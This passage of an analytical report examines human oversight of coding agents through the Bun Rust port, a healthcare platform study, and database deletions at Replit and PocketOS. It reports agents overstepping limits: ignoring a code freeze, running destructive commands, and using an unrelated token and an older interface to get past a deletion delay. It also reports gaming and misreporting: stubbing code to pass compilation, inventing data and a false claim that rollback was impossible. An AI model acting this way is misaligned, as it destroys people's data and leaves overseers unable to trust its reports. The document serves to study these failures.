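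She had already learned not to trust a test merely because it passed, so she had the failure each test was meant to catch recreated and checked that the test caught it. When the agents fixed a confirmed fault, they also searched for similar ones elsewhere and, where it made sense, added a test. These checks work well for known kinds of failure, but a backup monitor that watches the wrong thing can pass them if nobody thinks to try restoring a backup.

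Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with three published lists of common security weaknesses and the US rules for protecting electronic health records. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%), although she hadn't consulted any of these sources when building them. That is impressive for someone without training in the field, but the figure measures only whether a check exists, and all four failures in the table involved checks that existed.

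The study covers one operator and one platform. The operator helped create both the software and the rules for supervising it, which Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge may have made the account too favourable. They also can't say whether her methods led to fewer defects. The building and reviewing agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so they may have missed the same mistakes. Only the panel of models for difficult decisions included other companies' models.

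### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without language models, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when they have finished with it, and Bun had recurring crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, turns source code into a program and rejects many mistakes in handling memory before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's code from Zig to Rust while keeping its behaviour the same.

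Sumner has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, Claude Code runs on Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

He organised the work into about 50 workflows, scripts that Claude wrote at his request to start other Claude agents and pass work between them. In the basic pattern, one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the code change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

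| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a guide for translating Zig into Rust and a table of memory rules | Discussed the guide with Claude for three hours and read both documents |
| Trial | Translated three files, reviewed them and fixed them | Chose to test the method before using it on all 1,448 files |
| Translation | Wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, with 64 agents at the peak | Banned certain commands and split the agents into four groups |
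| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors | Told the reviewers to reject elaborate workarounds |
| Testing | Fixed failing tests until all passed | Limited how much of the machine the tests could use |
| Merging | | Checked that the tests were running, tried some commands and accepted the code |

About two minutes into the full translation, Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid commands that set aside or discard uncommitted changes. The agents were sharing a copy of the code, and some had run these commands on other agents' work. Later, Sumner found that the machine kept freezing because he had forgotten to raise a limit on its disk speed.

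Sumner doesn't say how many times he stepped in, but he describes at least five interventions: banning the commands, regrouping the agents, reorganising code with circular dependencies, tightening the reviewers' rules and isolating the tests. Five is few compared with the port's 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes), but each intervention changed the instructions or conditions for many agents at once, so a count of interruptions would understate his influence.

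According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning, partly while Sumner and his team slept. Sumner was then in what Park and colleagues call the Wait stage. But he writes that he spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output for problems. When he found one, he tried to fix it by having Claude change the workflows instead of editing the code himself.

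The two projects therefore divide the work as follows. The assignment to layers is an interpretation, as before.

| Question | Layer | Healthcare platform | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goals? | Targeting | Operator | Sumner |
| Who watched progress? | Monitoring | Operator at set points; agents and automatic checks between them | Sumner for most of the 11 days; reviewing agents for each change |
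| Who chose the steps? | Regulating | Coding agent, within an approach she approved | Agents within each task; Sumner for the order of the stages |
| Who corrected errors? | Regulating and tracking | Agents | Agents for the code; Sumner for the workflows |

Neither person worked only at the targeting layer. Sumner had stronger tests and more capable agents than the operator, but he also monitored more. He could understand what he was reading, and with so many agents running, a mistake in their instructions could quickly spoil a lot of work.

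### Agents that direct other agents

When agents work for other agents, the same four layers recur within the agents' share of the work. Whoever assigns a task sets its goal, and a workflow that assigns an agent to clear the compiler errors from one package does the targeting for that agent. The table shows the layers for the whole port and for one package within it.

| Layer | Whole port | One package with compiler errors |
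|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Sumner: the same Bun in Rust, passing the same tests | Workflow: no compiler errors, and no forbidden commands |
| Monitoring | Sumner reads the output and changes the workflows | Two agents look for reasons to reject each fix |
| Regulating | Sumner chooses which workflow to run next | One agent decides how to fix each error |
| Tracking | Workflows rerun tests and respond to failures | The agent edits the code but doesn't rerun the compiler |

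In the arrangement behind the last cell, the workflow ran the compiler once at the start and gave each agent a list of errors, because the compiler was slow and agents running it themselves would have got in one another's way. An agent could change a line but couldn't see whether the compiler now accepted it. Only the workflow could receive that feedback, on a later run. Control of a layer can therefore move up to the directing side simply because that side receives the results.

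A goal's meaning can also change with each handover. Sumner wanted all the packages to compile because a working program has to. When functions wouldn't compile, some agents met that goal by replacing them with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work. They also wrote long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Sumner then told the reviewers to treat code as wrong if a workaround needed a paragraph to justify it. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

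The reviewing agents already monitored each package, yet Sumner had to supply the rule. A reviewer who sees one change at a time can judge whether it contains a fault, but can't easily notice that dozens of agents have taken the same shortcut. Monitoring the whole port required someone to look across the packages and remember the purpose of getting them to compile. An agent could in principle do this too, but the person would then have to supervise that agent.

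The operator of the healthcare platform had that problem on a smaller scale. She directed her agents herself, but each time she added a reviewer or monitor, she had to work out what it had observed, what its verdict could prove and what it was allowed to do next. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that adding another reviewer moves part of the oversight problem without removing it. This fits all four of their failures, in which the operator could see a verdict but not what it was based on.

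### Why a test suite works as a goal

Sumner could leave so much to the agents because he had an unusually precise definition of when the work was done. Bun already had a suite of about 60,000 automatic tests with 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they work the same way whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust.

A test is a goal that a computer can check because it specifies an input and the required result. For example, "return $16.13 for this cancellation" needs no interpretation, unlike "credit customers fairly." The same test suite was also used at several layers of control in the port. Each failing test provided feedback for tracking by showing an agent what to correct. The number of failing test files, which fell from 972 to 23 in two days, showed whether the plan was working. Sumner would accept the code only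 if all tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The goal of the port is for the new program to give the same result as the old one for every input that users might supply, except where the old one was wrong. The test suite checks for the expected results on only a finite list of inputs, so a program that passes may still fail on any other input. The new program can also pass with a fault copied from the old one if the suite misses it, and one indexing error was copied from the Zig code to the Rust code in this way.

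A test can also fail because the program has improved. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message, to check that Bun would reject such a file without crashing. The Rust version used less memory at each level, so it read the whole file and failed the test. Someone then had to decide whether to change the test or the program, a targeting decision that the test suite couldn't make.

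People also have to keep the test suite out of the agents' reach, or at least watch it, as the rebuilt invoices in the billing example showed. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running before he accepted the code. The healthcare operator's silent audit shows why this check is worth a person's time.

Ferris and Bonilla compare this with FORTRAN, one of the first languages that a compiler translated into machine instructions. As checking every instruction by hand became impractical, programmers came to rely on proofs, standard tests and random testing of the compilers. Ferris and Bonilla note that the comparison is limited because a compiler doesn't have to guess what a vague request means and can't edit the tests used to check it.

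Bun's test suite existed before the port and gave the agents a target they hadn't set. The healthcare platform had no older version to imitate, so its operator judged whether work was done largely by what she saw in staging, and her tests accumulated as she found faults. Because a test written after a failure guards only against its return, she depended on the reviewing agents and her own use of the platform to find new kinds of problem, and neither could establish much about backups.

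### Defects and criticism after the merge

By 8 July, eight weeks after Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step was inside a debugging check that Rust removes from the version users install, so the feature worked in the developers' debug version but broke for users.

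Another regression came from a failure of monitoring. During translation, an agent replaced a size limit of 2,048 with a placeholder of 64 and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the proper value. The comment didn't reach whoever was planning the next phase, and nobody followed it up. The change cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit.

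*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report posted on GitHub, which hosts Bun's code, in the days after the merge. A function labelled safe in the new code could leave the program pointing at memory that was no longer valid. The compiler relies on such labels, so Rust gave less protection in those places than it appeared to. Developers noted that the problem arises only under particular patterns of use, and a proposed fix relabels the function.

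Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues more generally that the test suite missed many bugs in the Zig code, so it can't justify a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and says his relationship with the Bun project had already broken down. Sumner would dispute "unreviewed", because two Claude agents reviewed every line and he read a lot of the code himself beside the original. But he can't have read it all in 11 days, since at 500 lines an hour, the million lines the port added would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

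The objection is strong against the tests alone. The suite missed the old bugs and most likely the 19 new ones, since it had to pass before the merge. The objection is weaker against the whole method, which also used Rust's compiler, the original code as a reference, and reviewers that compared the new code with the original. Many of the Zig bugs concerned memory, and the compiler checks for such bugs even without tests. The mislabelled function shows that these other checks can miss bugs, but not that they miss many.

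AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Bun's port to Rust as serious engineering, citing its guides, trial run, reviewers and corrections. That description of the procedure is fair, and there is fairly good evidence from the program's use that the procedure worked. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, more than a month before Bun's first stable release containing the port. Willison found 563 Rust file names in his own installed copy of Claude Code, confirming that it used the Rust version. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

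The published bug counts don't settle the question. Sumner lists 128 bugs from the last Zig version that are fixed in the new one. Bun claims more than 2,900 fixed issues in the stable release notes and reports another 202 for the next version, 1.4.1. These totals include fixes from months of other work. The 19 regressions are only those found by July.

Gergely thinks others could repeat the process if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Those conditions are hard to meet together, and the healthcare project lacked both the engineer and the test suite.

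### What people understand of code that an agent wrote

Engineers who know their code well usually learned it by writing it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that knowledge when an agent writes the code. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students at two US colleges to one of two tools, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One, an agent, edited the student's code directly. The other, a chatbot, explained syntax and offered snippets of a few lines but couldn't see the code, so students had to write or adapt most of it themselves.

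The students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They then answered 12 questions about their code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning. Everyone had only the chatbot for this last task. The researchers hadn't told them about the questions or the second task in advance.

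Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they knew less about their code.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognise which of two equivalent snippets is theirs | 59% | 96% |
| Explain what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict how a change to the code would affect the site | 74% | 75% |

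The most striking result is in the second row, where agent users did little better than guessing (50%) at telling their own code from a substitute. The groups were level on the last row. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the website behaves without learning the code. The second explanation would fit the healthcare operator, who could judge a page by using it.

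The agent users' early advantage largely disappeared on the second task. They scored about 4 percentage points higher than the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. This is not a clear difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable one in either direction.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate why the gap was small. In the model, agent users gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less well, with a further 6 or so that neither factor explains. This breakdown is less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but couldn't assign understanding.

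How students used the agent may also have mattered. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt. The careful reviewers also knew more web programming beforehand, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. But even the careful reviewers averaged less than the chatbot users, which suggests that reading an agent's changes is a poor substitute for writing the code.

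The participants were students building a small game with a model from early 2025, and few professionals would choose a chatbot that can't see their code. The experiment also measured understanding by taking the agent away. A developer who always has an agent may not miss that understanding when adding a feature, but would miss it when deciding whether to believe the agent's explanation of a bug. Ferris and Bonilla cite the experiment as one reason to develop other controls for when people can't inspect all the code.

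Sumner avoided much of this loss by making the goal a translation that kept the structure of the Zig code. He says that anyone who understands the original will understand the result. He could therefore check Rust code he hadn't written against a program he knew. The team now plans to gradually rework the translation into more typical Rust. As the agents do more of that work, his knowledge of the Zig version will help him less in judging the code.

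## A coding agent that deleted a production database

Unlike the agents on the healthcare platform, Jason Lemkin's agent had access to production data, and in July 2025 it deleted his database. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was trying out Replit, a service where users describe an app in plain English and an agent writes and runs it. Most public information about the deletion comes from Lemkin's posts on X, Replit's replies and a later account on SaaStr's website, so the two parties with the most at stake supplied nearly all the evidence.

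### Nine days on Replit

Lemkin wanted a front end (the screens that people use) for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he was aiming for "a commercial grade app" and began posting daily updates on 13 July, his fourth day.

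Lemkin had reasons to distrust the agent by the end of the first week. Gizmodo reported that on Day 7 the agent described its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive". On Day 8 Lemkin complained that it was using invented data and reports to hide bugs and had misreported a test.

He had also ordered what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody changes the software. SFist (2025) quotes one of his standing instructions, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

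On 18 July, Day 9, Lemkin wrote that he had gone back to Replit the previous day "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes" and had rewritten the app's core pages with the agent, which then deleted the database. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post.

According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent first told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now "appears empty", without mentioning its own part in the loss. It later said it had caused the loss by running `npm run db:push` without his permission. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the one declared in the app's code, and it can delete whatever doesn't match. As with `make samples` in the billing example, this risk isn't clear from the name.

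The table puts the events in order. The layers are again an interpretation.

| July 2025 | Event | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| By the 17th | Lemkin orders a freeze and repeats the order | Targeting |
| 16th–17th | Agent ignores freezes and invents data and reports | Regulating, with false feedback to the layers above |
| Late on the 17th or overnight | Agent finds the database apparently empty and acts instead of asking | Monitoring |
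| Straight afterwards | Agent runs `npm run db:push` | Regulating |
| 18th | Agent reports the loss and says that recovery is impossible | Feedback to targeting, partly false |
| 18th | Lemkin tries to restore the data, and it works | Regulating, by Lemkin |
| 20th | Replit announces separate test and live databases | Targeting, for all its users |

### What the agent said about it

The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database, but this is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and one of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found such explanations wrong about 10% of the time. The agent's explanation also doesn't account for the deletion, because the command can't have emptied a database that was already empty. SaaStr says that some queries had returned nothing,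 which would fit a fault in the queries or the connection. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

Lemkin posted that the agent then said a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, LatestLY reports. The loss could have been permanent if he had believed this, but he tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Masad said the agent made the mistake because it didn't have access to the right internal documents. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

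### A correct limit that didn't hold

Lemkin said many times that he wanted no changes without his permission, and a freeze on "actions" covers a database command even if a freeze on "code" doesn't. He set the right limit at the targeting layer, and the agent violated it at the layers below.

The freeze may still have been less clear to the model than to Lemkin. He rewrote core pages with the agent on the same day he complained that it ignored freezes, so permission to make changes must have gone on and off within one long conversation, and the model had to work out whether a freeze was in effect. This doesn't excuse the command, but a freeze switch outside the conversation would have removed the ambiguity. Replit had no such switch, and according to SaaStr, a true code freeze was impossible to enforce on the platform.

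Lemkin was also mistaken about what the agent could reach. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the test and live versions shared a database. People who believe an agent is experimenting on a copy will set looser limits than they would if they knew it was working on the original.

Lemkin also depended on the model both to follow the limit he set and to report on its work. The limit and the reports were all text in the same chat. The model failed to follow the limit and got parts of its reports wrong. Without relying on the model, Lemkin could open the database himself, read the guide or press the rollback button, and the rollback saved his data.

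### What he could have seen, and how long he had

| Layer | What Lemkin could see | What he could have done | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The app, but not that test and live versions shared a database | Keep a separate copy of the data | Nine days |
| Monitoring | Ignored freezes, invented data | Stop using the agent, or take the live data out of the project | A day or two |
| Regulating | Nothing, because the command ran without a prompt | Refuse it, if the harness had asked | None |
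| Tracking | The command's output, if he was watching | Press stop | Probably seconds |

He probably wasn't watching when the agent deleted the database. Fast Company reported that he returned to the project and found the records gone, and the agent's first message mentioned the last time he had logged in.

Watching the agent might not have saved the database. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary folders. While testing the script's safeguards, Claude deleted his 700 GB home directory because its cleanup step reused the name of a variable that pointed there. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he stopped the process too late. He recovered most of the work from other records.

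TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes another case, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the copy contained links to the live files, and the agent's cleanup script followed them, deleting about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who stopped the script after ten seconds would already have lost around 5,000 files. The agent had planned to follow the instruction, and a mistake in its script caused the deletion, so the failure was at a lower layer than in Lemkin's case.

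The best chance to intervene in the Replit case therefore came through monitoring, a day or two before the deletion, when Lemkin already knew that the agent ignored freezes. After that, another warning in capitals was unlikely to work because the earlier ones had failed.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and pointed out that users could restore a project from backups with one click. He also announced that Replit was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

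Replit's main change was to give each app a separate development database for the agent to work on. It launched this in a test version for new apps. According to its current documentation, the agent sees live data only through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that it can read but not alter, whatever prompt it is given.

Live data is still at risk when a user publishes a new version of the app, because changes to the database's structure must then be applied to the production database. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes how the company uses a conventional software tool for this step instead of relying on a model's judgement. The documentation still warns that some changes need careful planning to avoid losing data. The user therefore regains control when publishing, but only if they understand what the new version will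 do to the existing data.

SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought a planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze. The user can safely ask the agent questions in that mode, but the protection ends when the user leaves it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. PocketOS's founder and the company that hosted the database both published detailed accounts. The accounts disagree on some points, which makes this record better than Replit's.

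*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the side of Crane, the founder. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses. The agent sent one request to Railway, the hosting company, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

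When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands. Crane treats this as proof that the agent broke explicit safety rules. But the quoted rule concerns commands for Git, the version control system, and deleting a volume isn't a Git command. A person would have understood the spirit of the rule, though the written limit at PocketOS was less exact than Lemkin's freeze, which covered every action.

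In both cases the agent hit an obstacle at the monitoring layer and changed the plan when it should have referred the problem to the person. Crane had no more chance to step in than Lemkin did, because neither the editor nor the host prompted him.

Replit had one database for everything, whereas PocketOS had separate staging and production environments. Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, also gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent bypassed this delay by using an older programming interface that deleted immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, so Crane restored one that was three months old. His customers spent a Saturday without records of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data and now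 applies the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says they can't, and that each one works as a master key. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token covered the whole account because the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Those limits restrict where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that would only let a program change web addresses, which leaves part of Crane's complaint unanswered.

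The table sorts the limits in both incidents by whether a model interpreted them or software enforced them.

| Limit | What applies it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's freeze | The model | The agent ran the command |
| Written rules at PocketOS | The model | The agent deleted the volume |
| Railway's 48-hour delay, as it stood in April | Software, in the dashboard only | The agent used another route |
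| Railway's narrower tokens | Software, if the customer picks one | The token covered the whole account |
| Replit's read replica, added later | Software | The agent can read live data but not change it |

The software controls in the third and fourth rows also failed. They worked as designed, but the agent found a route their designers had left open. Someone can close such a route permanently, whereas rewording a prompt only changes the odds that a model will comply. Software enforcement can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict an agent to planning. A reviewing model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, falls between a prompt and software enforcement, because the harness enforces a model's verdict.

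### What single cases can show

These incidents became public because they went wrong and because people like Lemkin and Crane have an audience. In *Poll*, a blog post prompted partly by Crane's account, Sutter says he regularly hears from companies about agents that delete production data or act when told not to. That suggests the public cases aren't isolated, but it doesn't give a rate. If agents ran ten million sessions in a month and ten deletions became public, the publicly known rate would be one in a million. If only one deletion in a hundred became public, the true rate would be one in 10,000, and we couldn't tell from news reports which rate was right.

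People also delete databases. *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) describes a backup company's list of ways to lose a project's code and history, only five of which depend on AI agents. The company sells protection against all of them, and the count doesn't show how often each one happens. Still, most of these risks existed before agents did. Railway's interface would have carried out the same request from a person's script.

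People can also be too quick to blame an agent. When the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season, a newspaper's sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have given an agent access to the server. The backups had also failed, which would have been a problem whether a person or an agent deleted the season.

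Abdelwahab argues that agents nevertheless differ from people, who know why they are typing a deletion command and tend to stop and ask for help when they notice a mistake. He says an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. This partly matches what happened on Replit, but he offers no figures, and he works for the company whose interface carried out the deletion.

No published study appears to compare how often agents and people delete production data while doing the same work with the same access. The nearest figures, Anthropic's rates of serious harm in flagged sessions, compare two ways of supervising an agent. A fair comparison would also need to count deletions that someone quietly undid, which rarely make the news for either group. Developers can decide how to limit an agent's access without that data. Choosing a narrower token takes a few minutes and is worth doing even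 if an agent would misuse the wider one only once in a million sessions.

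## Is control over the goals enough to count as meaningful control?

Choosing a narrower token limits the damage an agent can do, but the person who chose it may still have little say over the agent's work. Ethicists first debated how much say a person needs over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and that debate produced the standard of meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the standard an influential definition, intended also for civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

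### Reasons-tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that neither being present nor deliberately causing an outcome is enough for meaningful control. A person who is present may be unable to influence the parts of the process that matter, or may know too little to do so sensibly, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. A person who deliberately causes an outcome may still lack control if they don't understand what the system can really do.

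Instead, they set two conditions, reasons-tracking and tracing. Reasons-tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They call this "tracking", but it is unrelated to ECOM's tracking layer, the fast loop of acting and correcting, because an agent can correct its errors within seconds while pursuing something that nobody wants.

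The test for reasons-tracking is what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent can also obey a limit by accident. If a developer forbids changes to a folder and the task never calls for any, the agent's compliance doesn't show that the limit had any effect. Lemkin's agent kept changing his app during the freeze, much as it would have without one, so it wasn't tracking his reasons.

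The relevant reasons can also belong to a designer, a programmer or a lawmaker. When ChatGPT agent refused to transfer money between a user's accounts, it responded to OpenAI's reasons and overrode the user's. By this definition, a system can be under human control without being under its user's control. Control also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an officer who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it.

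Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. Nobody meets the condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

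The Replit case is similar. Lemkin was in charge of his project but didn't know that the test and live versions shared a database. Replit had built the service that way, but the public accounts don't show whether anyone there had considered how this would affect a customer who ordered a freeze.

Writers on weapons also disagree about whether control through planning is enough. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons keep sufficient control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require closeness in time or space. But they think planning can be enough only if the planner understands the weapon, and they doubt that following a procedure ensures this. A commander would have to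 judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

### Reasons close to the action and reasons behind it

A system may respond to some of a person's reasons and miss others. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) discuss cars that can switch between human and automatic driving, and compare reasons-tracking with Michon's levels of driving. They distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to an action and concern little else, such as braking now for a pedestrian, from distal reasons, which are more remote and general, such as arriving home safely. A car might brake, merge and give way correctly throughout a journey and still drive too fast for a driver who cares more about safety than speed.

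In the billing task, the agent had a good proximal reason to run `make samples`, because a test was failing. The distal reason for the task was to bill customers correctly, and rebuilding the samples did nothing to ensure that. The agent that booked the Chicago trip likewise kept to the budget but missed the traveller's wish to avoid losing money if her plans changed.

Distal reasons differ from the goals people set at the targeting layer because a person tells the system her goals but may never have put her distal reasons into words. The traveller made every decision about the stated goal, and the booking still failed to reflect what she cared about. Meaningful control therefore requires that the goals include enough of a person's distal reasons and that the agent act on them.

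### The case that goals can be enough

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument for control exercised in advance. Its main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 items an hour and she spends a minute checking each, checking takes 40 minutes of every hour, so the agent saves her little or no time.

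Checking only overall figures would save time but would not show whose requests the agent declines. In their example, the agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it declines 12 of 50 requests. That total looks reasonable, but it includes eight of the ten requests from students and only four of the other 40. The user considers supervising students part of her job, and she could not have seen the problem from any single refusal.

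Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content before the agent starts. The coding examples in the table and a few of the details for the secretary are this report's additions.

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | Secretary agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Answer routine mail and arrange meetings | Fix the billing test |
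| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Don't forward unpublished manuscripts | Don't change the public interface |
| Considerations | Reasons to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students depend on her supervision | Customers should pay the right amount |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand a decision back | A request is unlike any earlier one | A step would change what counts as a correct invoice |

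A written agenda gives people meaningful control only if something makes the agent respond to it, such as the model's training, checks inside the agent, or outside software that blocks actions. Otherwise, Baum and colleagues regard the agenda as no more than a statement of intent.

After a run, the leader reads what the agent did and compares it with the agenda. The pattern of refusals may reveal a commitment she had never written down. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two reasons she hadn't ranked. Other people, such as the neglected students, may raise objections. She then revises the agenda for the next run. For this to work, the agenda has to include the reasons for its rules, a person has to be able to read the records, and her changes have to take effect promptly.

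Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and present it as a complement to stepping in during the run. Escalation triggers define when the agent must bring the person back. In the oversight they defend, a person sets limits, answers when the agent hands something back, reads the results and corrects the limits, so they don't claim that writing a goal is enough.

Their account of responsibility doesn't depend on fault. If the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the leader still owes the people affected an explanation, because her role required her to protect such drafts and she had the chance to take precautions. She might show that nothing was wrong with her agenda, or admit a gap in it but explain why it would be unfair to blame her. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability,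 by analogy with strict offences in law, which don't require intention or negligence.

The argument can be put as four premises:

1. Reviewing every step defeats the purpose of delegating, and reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms.
2. A person can state the reasons that matter most in advance, in a form that governs the agent.
3. By inspecting finished runs, she can correct what she left out.
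4. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she can answer for what the agent does.

The Bun port had 6,778 commits, so reviewing every step would certainly have defeated its purpose. Sumner didn't rely on overall patterns either. He read the output and adjusted the workflows, a middle course that the dichotomy leaves out. But this took most of his time, and he knew the program well. Someone who delegates her mail to save time is unlikely to do the same.

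Whether advance instructions constrain an agent depends on what enforces them. Bun's tests enforced much of what Sumner wanted, and the agents couldn't argue their way past them. Lemkin's freeze was just as clear but did little to constrain the agent. The Chicago traveller's agent did follow her instructions, but she hadn't thought to mention refunds. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list all their reasons in advance, so they rely heavily on inspection.

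Inspecting finished runs works well for correcting mistakes that do little harm and tend to recur. If the secretary agent turns away too many students one week, the leader can see them the next. But the traveller had paid $853 before there was a finished run to inspect, and a better agenda would have helped only with later trips. For actions that can't be undone, the argument depends on the agenda's boundaries and escalation triggers, and the triggers work only if a person responds while the agent is running.

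A person can also be answerable for an agent without having meaningful control of it. PocketOS's founder owed his customers an explanation for the lost reservations even if he couldn't have known what his token allowed. Tracing requires more than answerability, because someone has to be in a position to understand what the system can do.

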